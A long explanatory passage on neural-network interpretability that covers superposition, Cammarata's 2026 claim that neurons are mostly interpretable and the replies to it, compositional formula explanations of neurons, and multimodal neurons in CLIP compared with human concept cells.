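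In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues, including Olah, turned the remark into a testable hypothesis in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of features x into a shorter list Wx and then restore it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where the weights W and the biases b are learned. They controlled how often each feature was present. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were usually present stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the network stored more of them, until it held all five in directions like the corners of a pentagon. Negative biases removed small false readings, much as subtracting 2 does in the example above. Without the ReLU, the networks never stored more features than they had dimensions. The experiments showed that ordinary training can produce superposition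 and that rare features encourage it, but they couldn't show that it happens in InceptionV1, where nobody has a list of the true features.

### A co-author changes his mind

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata rejected the interpretation of the car circuit that he had helped publish. He and Olah had found the circuit in 2019. It was the only example of superposition in the 2020 essay *Zoom In* and, he writes, the only one he ever saw. This is hard to reconcile with the essay itself, which listed superposition among patterns seen "over and over" in InceptionV1 and other networks. Cammarata also knows of no other circuit of the right shape published since.

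Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the piece an informal research essay and a working hypothesis. It draws on several months of studying neurons with better tools, tracking how they change during training, and retraining InceptionV1 in different sizes and with a different architecture. He concludes that the field's standard examples of polysemanticity and superposition were misreadings.

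His main objection to the 2020 account of the car circuit is that no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons. This would be like removing the car reader from the three-neuron example. The direction (1, 1, 1)/√3 would still exist, but it would no longer store anything, and a car would just happen to activate the three neurons. If he is right, the circuit isn't an example of superposition, whatever the dog neurons turn out to detect. One could check this fairly directly because the next layer has only 832 channels, although the recovered feature might itself be spread over several of them.

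According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on a Chinese technology site, Cammarata thinks the neurons instead detect whether an object faces the camera head-on, with its two sides symmetrical, such as a dog looking into the lens or a car seen from the front. In his account, later layers use this information in the circuits for both dogs and cars. His team reached this interpretation by using automated agents to run ablations and to trace gradients through the circuit, which shows how a small change in one neuron affects the others.

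On this account, the neurons looked like dog neurons because of how feature visualization works. InceptionV1 has many more detectors for dogs than for cars, so an optimization that starts from noise tends to drift toward a dog and stay there. The image then shows a dog even if the neuron would respond just as well to the front of a van. This is plausible because Nguyen and colleagues had seen something similar in AlexNet, where a neuron that responded to photocopiers, trucks and dogs produced a yellow dog from every starting image.

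The two interpretations make different predictions about cars seen from the side. A side view has windows above wheels, so it should activate the car neuron in mixed4c. If the next layer stores "car", the dog neurons should respond to side views and front views alike. If the dog neurons detect things that face the camera, they should respond much less to the side view, and they should also respond to owls, buses and human faces seen from the front. Testing the neurons on photographs of the same cars from different angles would do much to settle the question.

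### V shapes

Cammarata similarly interprets neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces and car fronts, as a detector of V shapes. According to Leiphone, it responds to the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame, the tapering fronts of cars and the V-shaped sprays of water from fireboats. Round objects such as balls, wheels and round faces suppress it.

His team found this with a stricter version of feature visualization. Ordinary optimization maximizes the neuron's activation, and because ImageNet contains so many animals, whiskers and fur appear in the resulting images. The stricter version keeps the optimization close to the activations that real images produce. The researchers also looked at both poles of the neuron, the inputs that raise its total the most and those that lower it the most. A good description should account for both.

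The fireboats are the most convincing part of this evidence. A spray of water is unrelated to cats or cars, so a property invented to connect those two would be unlikely to apply to it. The V shape also explains why the 2017 description included foxes, though it doesn't obviously explain the cat legs in the 2020 description.

The evidence from round shapes is harder to interpret because the ReLU outputs 0 for any total at or below zero. A wheel that pushes the neuron's total below zero gives the same activation as a blank wall with a total of exactly zero. The negative pole is evidence about the weights that feed into 4e:55, but the neuron's output to later layers is the same for the wheel and the wall.

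The stricter constraints also make it harder to tell how much of the picture comes from the neuron. Testing the neuron on plain drawings would avoid this problem. If a black V on a white background strongly activates 4e:55, and the activation falls as the two lines bend into a circle, then the neuron detects V shapes. If the V strongly activates it only when combined with fur or chrome, the shape is at most part of what the neuron detects.

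### Recursive generalization

Some mixed neurons have no single shape or property that covers all their inputs. Cammarata proposes that these form through "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first learns to detect one thing, then something closely related, then something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

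Leiphone gives an example with pictures. A neuron that detects yellow rapeseed flowers may start to respond to other yellow things and, because the flowers are rounded, to other round things. It may also start to respond to animals in fields of flowers, including dogs, and eventually to broccoli. Someone who saw only the first and last steps would call the neuron polysemantic.

Recursive generalization differs from both abstraction and compression. An abstraction has one description that fits every input, but "iy" and "do it yourself" have nothing in common except the step that leads from one to the other. Under compression, inputs share a neuron because they rarely interfere, so knowing one of them barely helps predict the others. Under recursive generalization, knowing one input narrows down what else the neuron is likely to respond to. That would make a mixed neuron much easier to study,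 even if it never comes to respond to only one kind of input.

A long enough chain of associations can connect any two inputs, and someone could invent one without examining the network. For example, cat faces lead to eyes, eyes to round lights, and round lights to cars. Researchers can test the explanation by saving copies of the network throughout training. If it is right, the neuron should respond to "iy" before "diy", and to "diy" before "do it yourself". It would be evidence against the explanation if the neuron began responding to unrelated inputs at the same time, or later began responding to an input unlike any it already responded to.

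Cammarata writes that he first described the idea in a 2021 paper, before he had watched neurons grow during training, and that it has since held up everywhere he has looked. He also retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the hardest-to-interpret neurons he could find, and they grew into what he considers reasonable neighboring territory. Because it is hard to judge what counts as reasonable, a fair test would mix the true chains with false ones and ask other people to tell them apart.

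### Retraining InceptionV1

Researchers who first studied InceptionV1 found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, and Leiphone puts the usual estimate at 5%. If superposition didn't cause the mixture, something else made the network's deep layers hard to read. Cammarata blames the architecture, which he says made the later layers overflow. He also says weak interpretability tools made the result look even worse.

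He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, with changes that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn better. In the new version, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easily interpretable, and he describes the rest of the network as broadly legible. Leiphone names ConvNeXt as an example of a modern architecture in which more than 99% of the last layer's neurons are readable. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that, unlike InceptionV1, uses residual connections, which add a block's input to its output so that information can bypass the block's neurons.

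Better tools can't fully explain the improvement, because Cammarata still finds the deep layers messy when he retrains the original architecture. The result is therefore good evidence that a network of this size can do the task without many unreadable neurons in its last layer, but weaker evidence about why the original network had them.

A residual connection, for example, reduces how much each layer has to carry. In the original network, the car feature had to pass through mixed4d or disappear. With a residual connection, the car neuron's output could skip that layer, leaving all 528 channels free for other features. The layer would have the same number of neurons but fewer features to represent. Mixed neurons might then disappear for the reason the compression explanation predicts, which makes "overflow" similar to a shortage of room.

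A shortage of channels is also least likely in the last layer, which has 1,024 channels feeding into 1,000 class neurons, slightly more than one per category. The middle layers, where the car circuit is, would be a harder test. "Easily interpretable" is a judgement. Gale and colleagues asked panels of volunteers to judge AlexNet's neurons, and using the same procedure on the retrained network would make the 99% easier to compare with earlier figures.

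Cammarata's experiments with network size bear more directly on the idea that a shortage of neurons forces unrelated things together. If it does, the smallest networks should have had the strangest mixtures. He trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. Smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars.

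In an even more extreme test, which Leiphone describes, he reduced layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings, replacing about ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles, and two others responded to various kinds of circles.

The layer mixed3b may be the wrong place to look for superposition. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues stored overlapping features only when those features were rare. When features were common and there wasn't room for all of them, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. Curves and edges occur somewhere in nearly every photograph, although any particular curve is less common at any particular position. Merging similar curves may be the least damaging way to save room with features like these. Cars and dogs are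 much rarer and hardly resemble each other, so squeezing mixed4d in the same way would be more informative.

Sparse autoencoders give mixed evidence on the early layers. They have uncovered curve detectors in InceptionV1 that fill gaps between the angles that single neurons cover, and they have split some mixed neurons into purer features. These could be the hidden features that the superposition hypothesis predicts, but a tool that looks for combinations of neurons would find the extra curve detectors even if the network weren't short of neurons, because a curve at an in-between angle activates both neighboring detectors. According to Leiphone, Cammarata also found that the features from sparse autoencoders responded several times more broadly than the original neurons, which would suggest that the tool creates some of the mixture.

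### Replies to the essay

An OpenAI researcher known as roon called the essay an important moment in the history of science. Others were much less enthusiastic. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* relays several replies that *MIT Technology Review* collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability.

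Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton put the share of the best models' workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%. Understanding could be that limited even if most neurons were readable, because a list of everything each neuron responds to would not explain how thousands of them work together to produce an answer.

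These objections are mostly about the prospects for understanding large models, and they don't challenge the car circuit or the V shape. The debate has since moved to language models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supported Cammarata's view, while *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) questioned how far it holds as models grow.

Cammarata has said that some readers took his claims too far and that the findings are not a full solution. He also considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

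## Describing mixed neurons with logical formulas (2020)

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) studied a whole layer rather than a single neuron like 4e:55, the possible V-shape detector. They wanted to know how many of the layer's neurons had learned a meaningful abstraction and how many simply responded to unrelated things.

Network Dissection gives each neuron a single label, which can be too crude. A neuron that responds to many kinds of sports field might be labeled "bullring" because the dataset has no label for sports fields in general. Mu and Andreas therefore extended the method to allow descriptions that join several labels with AND, OR and NOT.

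### Building a formula

The labels came from Broden's scene photographs, in which people had marked 1,105 scenes, objects, parts and colours. For each neuron, the procedure has four steps:

1. Find the neuron's active region, as in Network Dissection.
2. Score every single concept by its overlap with that region and keep the ten best.
3. Extend each of the ten with every other concept, using AND, OR or AND NOT. Score the results and keep the ten best.
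4. Repeat the third step until the formulas reach a set length, such as three or ten concepts, and report the one with the highest score.

Keeping only the best few candidates at each step is called beam search. There are about 12 billion possible formulas with three concepts, but each step of the search scores only about 33,000.

One neuron's formula was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Some invented numbers show how such a formula can describe a neuron better than any single label. Suppose the neuron is active on 100 pixels, 60 labelled "water" and 40 labelled "river", and none of them is blue. The two labels also cover 100 pixels where the neuron is inactive, and 90 of those are blue.

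| Formula | Pixels covered | Active pixels covered | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 120 | 60 | 60/160 = 0.38 |
| River | 80 | 40 | 40/140 = 0.29 |
| Water OR river | 200 | 100 | 100/200 = 0.50 |
| (Water OR river) AND NOT blue | 110 | 100 | 100/110 = 0.91 |

Real scores are far lower. Mu and Andreas studied the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network trained to recognize scenes from the Places collection. With one concept per neuron, the average score was 0.059. With formulas of up to ten concepts, it rose 68% to 0.099, and longer formulas added little.

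The "bullring" neuron's score rose more than most, from 0.05 to 0.12 with three concepts and to 0.17 with ten. The longest formula included pitches, baseball fields and several kinds of court, and excluded football fields.

### Sorting neurons by hand

A formula lists the concepts that activate a neuron, but a person still has to judge whether those concepts are related. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons along with their ten-concept formulas. They judged that 88 neurons (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and 40 (31%) were polysemantic.

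| Judgement | Neurons | Example of such a formula |
|---|---|---|
| One visual idea, related labels | 50 | Vineyard OR orchard OR corn field |
| One visual idea, labels with unrelated meanings | 28 | Cradle OR bus OR fire escape (vertical rails) |
| A narrower version of a label | 10 | (Water OR river) AND NOT blue |
| Polysemantic | 40 | Bookcase OR fire station OR book |

The second row is the most relevant to mixed neurons. Cradles, buses and fire escapes all have rails, but Broden has no label for rails, so the three can look unrelated. If Mu and Andreas had missed the visual resemblance in all 28 of these cases, they would have counted 68 of the 128 neurons, or 53%, as polysemantic.

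The reverse mistake is also possible. The longer formula for the bookcase neuron includes garage doors, video shops and libraries. Shelves and garage doors both have long parallel lines, so another judge might have called this a visual idea too. Mu and Andreas did the sorting themselves and reported no independent check, so the 31% is a rough figure. It still suggests that many neurons with odd-looking lists of labels have a simpler description, at least at their highest activations.

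### Accuracy in two tasks

Mu and Andreas also examined a network for natural language inference, which takes two sentences and classifies the first as implying the second, contradicting it or doing neither. They trained it on 570,000 sentence pairs and studied 1,024 neurons in its last hidden layer, leaving out those rarely active. The concepts were mostly common words and parts of speech in either sentence, along with how many words the two sentences shared.

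For each neuron in the two networks, they measured the whole network's accuracy on only the inputs that activated that neuron. In the scene network, accuracy tended to be higher for neurons with higher overlap scores (a correlation of 0.31). In the language network, the relationship was reversed (−0.60).

Mu and Andreas attributed the difference to what the formulas could describe. The image formulas described objects, which are good evidence about a scene, but the language formulas described single words, which are not enough to decide whether one sentence implies another. A language neuron that fits such a formula well is therefore probably using a shortcut. For example, one neuron was active when the second sentence contained "nobody", and it made the network more likely to answer "contradiction".

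These correlations don't show whether polysemantic neurons help or harm accuracy. The formula "bookcase OR fire station OR book" has an overlap score of 0.098, almost exactly the average for ten-concept formulas, so a mixed neuron can count as fairly interpretable by this measure. Mu and Andreas also didn't remove any neurons in this analysis, and some scenes may be easier both to label and to classify.

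### Copy-paste inputs

A correct formula should predict what happens when someone changes the input. Both layers Mu and Andreas studied feed directly into the class neurons, so they could use the weights to see which neurons most supported each class. They then edited inputs by hand to activate or suppress those neurons.

One neuron responded to water that isn't blue, and it strongly supported the prediction "swimming hole". When the researchers turned the water blue in a photograph of a swimming hole, the network's prediction changed to "grotto". Several other networks trained on the same scenes made the same mistake, which suggests that they had all learned it from the training photographs.

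Another neuron contributed to predictions of "clean room" (a dust-free workshop) and also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room". This happened only in the network the researchers had studied, but there it worked for most igloo sizes and positions. Pasting a cradle into a street produced "fire escape" less reliably.

The researchers used the "nobody" neuron to make the language network give a wrong answer. They started with a sentence about three women preparing a meal in a kitchen and a second sentence, "The ladies are cooking." They then changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which the first neither implies nor contradicts, but the network answered "contradiction".

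The edits are better evidence than overlap alone because they show that the described inputs can affect the network's answer, but there are only a few of them. One reviewer, in NeurIPS's reviews of *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), called the examples tantalizing and pointed out the lack of large-scale measurements. The igloo example also doesn't show why the neuron responds to both igloos and clean rooms. Both are full of bright white surfaces, and a patch of plain white wall would have tested whether those surfaces alone were enough.

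### Why a good fit doesn't show a single concept

The method's main weakness is that OR can join any two things. The imaginary neuron from the discussion of Network Dissection has half of its active pixels on cats and half on cars. "Cat" and "car" each score 0.11, while "cat OR car" scores 0.125. The combined formula describes the neuron better, but that isn't evidence that cats and cars have anything in common.

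The arithmetic shows how easily this happens. Write the overlap score as I/U, the intersection divided by the union. Adding a concept with OR brings in i more active pixels and e inactive ones. The new score is

(I + i) / (U + e)

which is higher than I/U exactly when i/e is greater than I/U. At the average starting score of 0.059, a new concept therefore helps if it adds more than about 6 active pixels for every 100 inactive ones. That is still about 11 times the neuron's usual rate of activity, so the listed concepts do tend to activate the neuron. But they don't have to be related to one another.

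In Mu and Andreas's own examples, the improvement in fit barely distinguishes the neurons they called polysemantic from the others. Among 30 neurons in their appendix, moving from one concept to three raised the average score by 43% for the 11 polysemantic neurons and by 49% for the other 19. One polysemantic neuron, for gyms and windmills, rose from 0.031 to 0.112 with ten concepts, a much larger relative gain than the bullring neuron's from one concept to three.

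Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, objected that Mu and Andreas used the same score to choose formulas and to judge them, which favours longer formulas by design. They proposed taking the images that contain what a formula describes and measuring the share in which the neuron's active region touches it. The original overlap score was higher for a three-concept formula than for a single concept in 99.8% of ResNet-18's neurons, but with the new measure the single concept scored higher in 56%.

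However, this measure is biased toward descriptions that are too narrow. If a neuron responds reliably to cats and cars, "cat" alone can get a perfect score while leaving out half of what the neuron does. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures by randomly deleting labels from a correct description or adding labels to it. A measure closely related to Makinwa and colleagues' often failed to detect the loss of half the labels. Overlap was one of five measures that passed both tests, so it is a reasonable way to judge how completely a formula covers a neuron's behaviour. Oikarinen and colleagues also recommend testing a description on data that weren't used to find it, since a long formula can fit chance patterns in one dataset.

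The beam search seems to be a smaller problem. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that always finds the best formula of a given length. When formulas contained three concepts, ordinary beam search returned a different formula for 9% of the neurons they tested in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a network called DenseNet. The better formulas scored only slightly higher. For the ResNet-18 neurons where the two formulas differed, the average score rose from 0.073 to 0.077.

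Some of the discarded formulas were misleading. One was "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which seems to mean that the neuron doesn't respond to ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms, so nobody could tell whether the neuron would respond to them.

### Missing labels

A formula can use only the concepts that someone has labelled. When the right label is missing, the formula may list several things for a neuron that has one meaning, as it did for the rails neuron. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, addressed this by having another AI model mark any concept a researcher names. They found a neuron that seemed to respond to shops and shop windows, for which their dataset had no labels. Its formula consisted of terms such as "trade name" and "brand name". After they added the missing concepts,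 the new formula included them and scored higher.

The formulas also depend on whether the labels come from the model or from humans. Even with the same list of concept names, the two sets of formulas shared only 56% of their concepts at the highest activations. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player" for the same kind of object.

A poor choice of images can produce nonsensical explanations. When La Rosa and Gilpin used labelled scene photographs to study a network trained only to recognize bird species, one of the best-matching concepts was "pool table". *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) addresses this dependence on the choice of images by repeating the analysis on resampled datasets. It gives each neuron a set of possible concepts, with a guaranteed probability that the set includes the true one.

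### Weaker activations

Mu and Andreas's formulas for the scene network describe only the top 0.5% of activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each neuron's nonzero activations into five ranges and found a three-concept formula for each range. Some neurons responded to one subject across the ranges, such as streets in increasingly specific settings as the activation rose. Another neuron responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

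La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons and judged about 85% to be polysemantic over the full activation range, compared with the 31% Mu and Andreas found at the top of the range. Part of this increase comes from having more chances to find a mixture. If each of five ranges independently had a 31% chance of looking mixed, 84% of neurons would look mixed in at least one. La Rosa and colleagues call their evaluation subjective and the figures only an indication.

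The results for the weakest activations also show that high scores can be misleading. Formulas for the lowest range had an average overlap of 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the highest. But 93% of the neurons the researchers checked had only a generic formula in the lowest range, such as "black OR blue OR grey", which covers much of almost any photograph. Untrained networks produced the same kind of formula.

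Weak activations still affect the network's performance. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off each channel of a 50-layer network in turn and measured how much this changed the network's performance on each image. The 0.2% of images that most activated a channel accounted for only 1.5% of the channel's total effect on average, and the top 10% accounted for 31%.

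They proposed describing neurons with weighted sums instead of formulas, so that a description can predict how strongly each concept activates the neuron. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A formula for the top 0.5% could easily miss the animals. (The two may not be unrelated, since sled dogs work in snow.)

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that in language models, too, different concepts tended to produce different levels of activation in the same polysemantic neuron, with limited overlap. Later layers could partly separate the concepts by activation strength alone. Suppose a neuron's activation is usually about 8 for snow and 3 for dogs. A later neuron with a weight of 1 and a bias of −5 would respond to snow but not to dogs. It would also fail to respond to a faint patch of snow that produced an activation of 3, so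 the network would need other neurons to distinguish that patch from a dog.

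## Neurons in CLIP that respond to pictures and words (2021)

Mu and Andreas found neurons that respond to unrelated objects, such as cradles and fire escapes, because the objects look alike. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) described neurons that respond to inputs about the same subject even though the inputs look nothing alike. They found these neurons in CLIP, an image-recognition system that OpenAI had trained on captions instead of category labels.

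### Learning from captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with text that appeared with it. To cover many subjects, they searched for texts containing any of 500,000 words and phrases and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each word or phrase.

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. Each training step uses 32,768 pictures and their captions, which makes about 1.07 billion possible pairings. Training raises the cosine similarity of the two lists for the correct pairings and lowers it for the others. Radford and colleagues had first tried training the system to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned much more slowly that way.

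To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the most similar one. With this method, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's training images.

Training on captions encourages a network to learn different things than training on labels does. ImageNet has no category for any politician, so a network trained on it gains little from learning to tell politicians apart. But when several captions in a batch are about speeches, CLIP can match a photograph of a speech to the right caption only if it recognizes who is speaking or where.

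Goh and colleagues studied CLIP's image encoder, mainly in a mid-sized version called RN50x4, a convolutional network that uses about four times as much computation as ResNet-50. They focused on its last convolutional layer, which has about 2,560 neurons.

### The Spider-Man neuron

Neuron 244 in RN50x4 responds to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man. It also responds to comic-book drawings of him, spider-shaped icons and a picture of the word "spider". Spider-Man's secret identity, Peter Parker, and heroes and villains from the films activate it too.

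Goh and colleagues call such neurons multimodal because they respond to both pictures and writing. The writing has to be in the picture, since the image encoder never receives the caption. Goh and colleagues compared neuron 244 with a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to photographs of faces but barely responds to drawings of faces or to text.

"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" describes many such neurons in CLIP. A "yellow" neuron responds to the colour and to the written words "banana" and "lemon". A happiness neuron responds to smiles and to the word "joy". Neurons for regions of the world respond to country names, local architecture, clothing and wildlife, and often to their region on an unlabelled map.

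Goh and colleagues printed words over 1,000 ImageNet photographs to test how strongly writing affects the network's output. Adding the word "trash" changed the top label to "waste container" in 95.4% of cases.

A shape detector like the proposed V-shape neuron can't explain neuron 244, because no simple visual property covers a masked man, a garden spider and a six-letter word. Goh and colleagues took the variety as a sign of abstraction because the inputs share a subject. Someone who had seen only the costume photographs and guessed "Spider-Man" could have predicted the response to the villains and to the word. By contrast, the turtles that activate Nguyen and colleagues' fc6 neuron give no reason to predict that it also responds to trucks.

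### The Halle Berry neuron

Goh and colleagues compared the Spider-Man neuron with a cell in a human brain. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded neurons in eight epilepsy patients, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began. They showed each patient about 94 pictures, noted which ones produced a response, and later showed three to eight different pictures of the same people and things.

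One cell in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her written name. It also responded to her dressed as Catwoman, but not to other people in the costume.

Such cells were a small minority. Of 993 units (single neurons, or small groups that the electrode couldn't separate), 132 responded to at least one picture. Of those, 51 responded consistently to different pictures of a particular person, building, animal or object, and eight responded to both a person and the person's written name. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) found more such cells in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*. They recorded 314 units that each responded to exactly one of the pictures shown, and 86 of them also responded to the written name.

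Eight of the 51 consistent units that Quian Quiroga and colleagues found responded to two individuals, or to an individual and an object, and the researchers did not claim that each cell represents only one thing. They also pointed out that if each cell did, they would have been unlikely to find the right picture so quickly. If a patient knows 10,000 people and things, and each cell responds to only one of them, then 94 pictures would include the right one for fewer than one cell in a hundred. The researchers found responses much more often than that, so most of these cells probably also respond to things that the patient wasn't shown.

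Only the patient's experience explains how some of those other things are related. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston and to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, but not to the rest of the cast. Another neuron responded to an airplane and to Leslie Nielsen, an actor who appeared in the film *Airplane!*. A researcher who didn't know the film would probably have called that neuron polysemantic.

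Neuroscientists also disagree about whether visual resemblance could explain such cells' responses, just as researchers disagree about neurons that respond to both cats and cars. Arruda and Quian Quiroga discuss a recent study that attributes some responses to visual features shared by faces. They object that the study showed each picture only once, and that the responses came about 438 milliseconds after the picture, which is late for visual perception and more typical of memory.

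Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues (2022) compared CLIP with the brain more directly in *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*, using brain scans of five people who had looked at 50 images. For every pair of images, they measured how different the two patterns of brain activity were, and checked whether a network's activations differed in the same way. Networks trained on both images and language matched the hippocampus better, as a group, than networks trained on only one of them. But CLIP alone was not significantly better than an ordinary ResNet-50. The scans can't resolve single cells, and the researchers had to restrict the analysis to the 30 spots in the hippocampus that responded most strongly, because the region as a whole gave no reliable signal. These results only weakly support the idea that individual CLIP neurons resemble the Halle Berry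 cell.

### Why "topic" and not "grandmother"

Neuroscientists use "grandmother neuron" for a hypothetical cell that responds only to one specific thing, such as a person's grandmother. Goh and colleagues thought the name didn't suit CLIP's neurons, which also respond, more weakly, to related things. For example, a Barack Obama neuron responds weakly to Michelle Obama, and a morning neuron to breakfast. The researchers also avoided "concept neuron", a common name for cells like the Halle Berry neuron, because it might lead people to read too much into the artificial neurons.

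The researchers preferred to think of these neurons as a visual version of topic features. A topic feature in a language model responds to words that often appear together, so one for baseball might respond to "pitcher", "inning" and the names of teams. The text encoder probably learns such features, and training rewards the two encoders for agreeing, which encourages the image encoder to learn counterparts. An earlier version of CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to predict captions word by word, had similar neurons, so the matching task doesn't seem to be essential. Showing that language is essential would require training the same image encoder on the same pictures without text.

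CLIP doesn't have a separate neuron for every topic it can recognize. It represents most of the people it recognizes with combinations of related neurons. Which people have their own neuron varies between versions of CLIP, and Donald Trump was the only person with one in every version. OpenAI also reported that CLIP could often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood, but that its researchers never found a San Francisco neuron. The city also didn't seem to break down neatly into neurons for things like "California" and "city".

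Emotions do seem to break down this way. Goh and colleagues combined the weights between the two encoders with sentences such as "I feel jealous" to find which image neurons the text encoder relies on for each emotion. Jealousy came out as a success neuron plus a grumpy neuron, and boredom as a relaxed neuron plus the grumpy one. They checked this by raising the activation of the top neuron in each combination while CLIP processed a blank image, and the score for the right emotion word increased. The published combinations are tidier than the raw results because they removed by hand any neurons that responded to pairs of letters or words.

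More neurons count as having a single meaning if the standard is a shared topic rather than one kind of object. For example, one neuron responds to both immigration and Latin America, which Goh and colleagues regard as a bias that CLIP learned from the internet. The two are a single topic only in the sense that they often appear together in the training data.

### Drawing one facet at a time

A neuron that responds to photographs, drawings and writing is difficult to show in one optimized image. Nguyen and colleagues had separated these facets by starting the optimization from averages of real photographs, while Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had rewarded differences between the images. Goh and colleagues developed a third method, faceted feature visualization, in which the researcher chooses a theme, such as text, faces or architecture, and the optimization is steered toward the part of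 the neuron's response that fits that theme.

The method first needs a way to recognize the theme. The researchers collected example images and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish them from ordinary pictures using the activations of an earlier layer. The probe gives each of those activations a weight, positive if it is evidence for the theme. The optimization then searches for the image x with the highest value of

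f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here g(x) is the list of activations that the image produces in the earlier layer, and f turns that list into the neuron's activation. The first term is therefore ordinary feature visualization. In the second term, w is the list of probe weights. The gradient, ∇f(g(x)), lists how much the neuron's activation would rise for a small increase in each earlier activation. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and wᵀ multiplies the result by the probe weights and adds everything up.

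The gradient filters out earlier neurons that don't affect the neuron being studied. Suppose an earlier layer has one neuron for the letters of "spider", one for the letters of "bank" and one for a webbed mask. The Spider-Man neuron gives the "spider" and mask neurons a weight of 2 and the "bank" neuron a weight of 0, so the gradient is (2, 0, 2). The probe for the text theme has weights (1, 1, −1). Each item in the picture gives its neuron an activation of 1.

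| Picture | Neuron's activation | Score without the filter, f(g(x)) + wᵀg(x) | Score with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "spider" | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| "spider" and "bank" | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Webbed mask | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both versions favour the word over the mask. Without the filter, though, the score also rises when the optimization adds "bank", text that has nothing to do with the neuron. The filter removes that gain. Goh and colleagues found that the filtered version produced far better pictures. A similar change also greatly improved the older method of rewarding differences.

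The researcher supplies the themes, so the method is better for checking a suspected facet than for discovering an unexpected one. For example, if a neuron responded to actors and dinosaurs, a theme of faces could produce a clear image of an actor with no sign of a dinosaur.

### Labelling images at every activation level

To find out how a neuron behaves below its maximum activation, Goh and colleagues divided its range of activations into equal intervals and took the same number of images from each. They had to run millions of images through the network to fill the most extreme intervals. A person then sorted the images into categories without knowing how strongly each one had activated the neuron.

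The researchers labelled about 650 images for the Donald Trump neuron and measured its activation in standard deviations from zero. More than 90% of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. (Neurons tend to produce such extreme values far more often than a normal distribution would predict.) Images of people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, activated the neuron more weakly.

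The images at the other end of the range produced negative totals, which the ReLU then turns into zero. They included pictures of rappers, the video game *Fortnite* and civil rights activists. Only four of the labelled images concerned black or gay rights, so the researchers collected 20 more through an image search, without looking at their activations first. The new images reliably produced totals of roughly −3 to −6 standard deviations.

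This kind of sampling shows what an image probably contains if the activation is high, but not how often the neuron fails to respond to its subject. Suppose a million images include 1,000 of Trump, and half of those produce an activation near zero. Those 500 are scattered among hundreds of thousands of other images near zero. A sample of 50 from that interval would almost certainly include none of them, so the neuron would seem to respond to every picture of Trump even though it missed half.

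Goh and colleagues also searched for photographs of eleven well-known people speaking at a microphone, then measured the neuron's activation for each person. Trump's photographs produced the highest activations, and activations for the other ten people roughly followed how closely people associate them with him. This is better evidence than the top images alone that the neuron responds to a topic, because a neuron that detected only Trump would have responded to the other ten alike.

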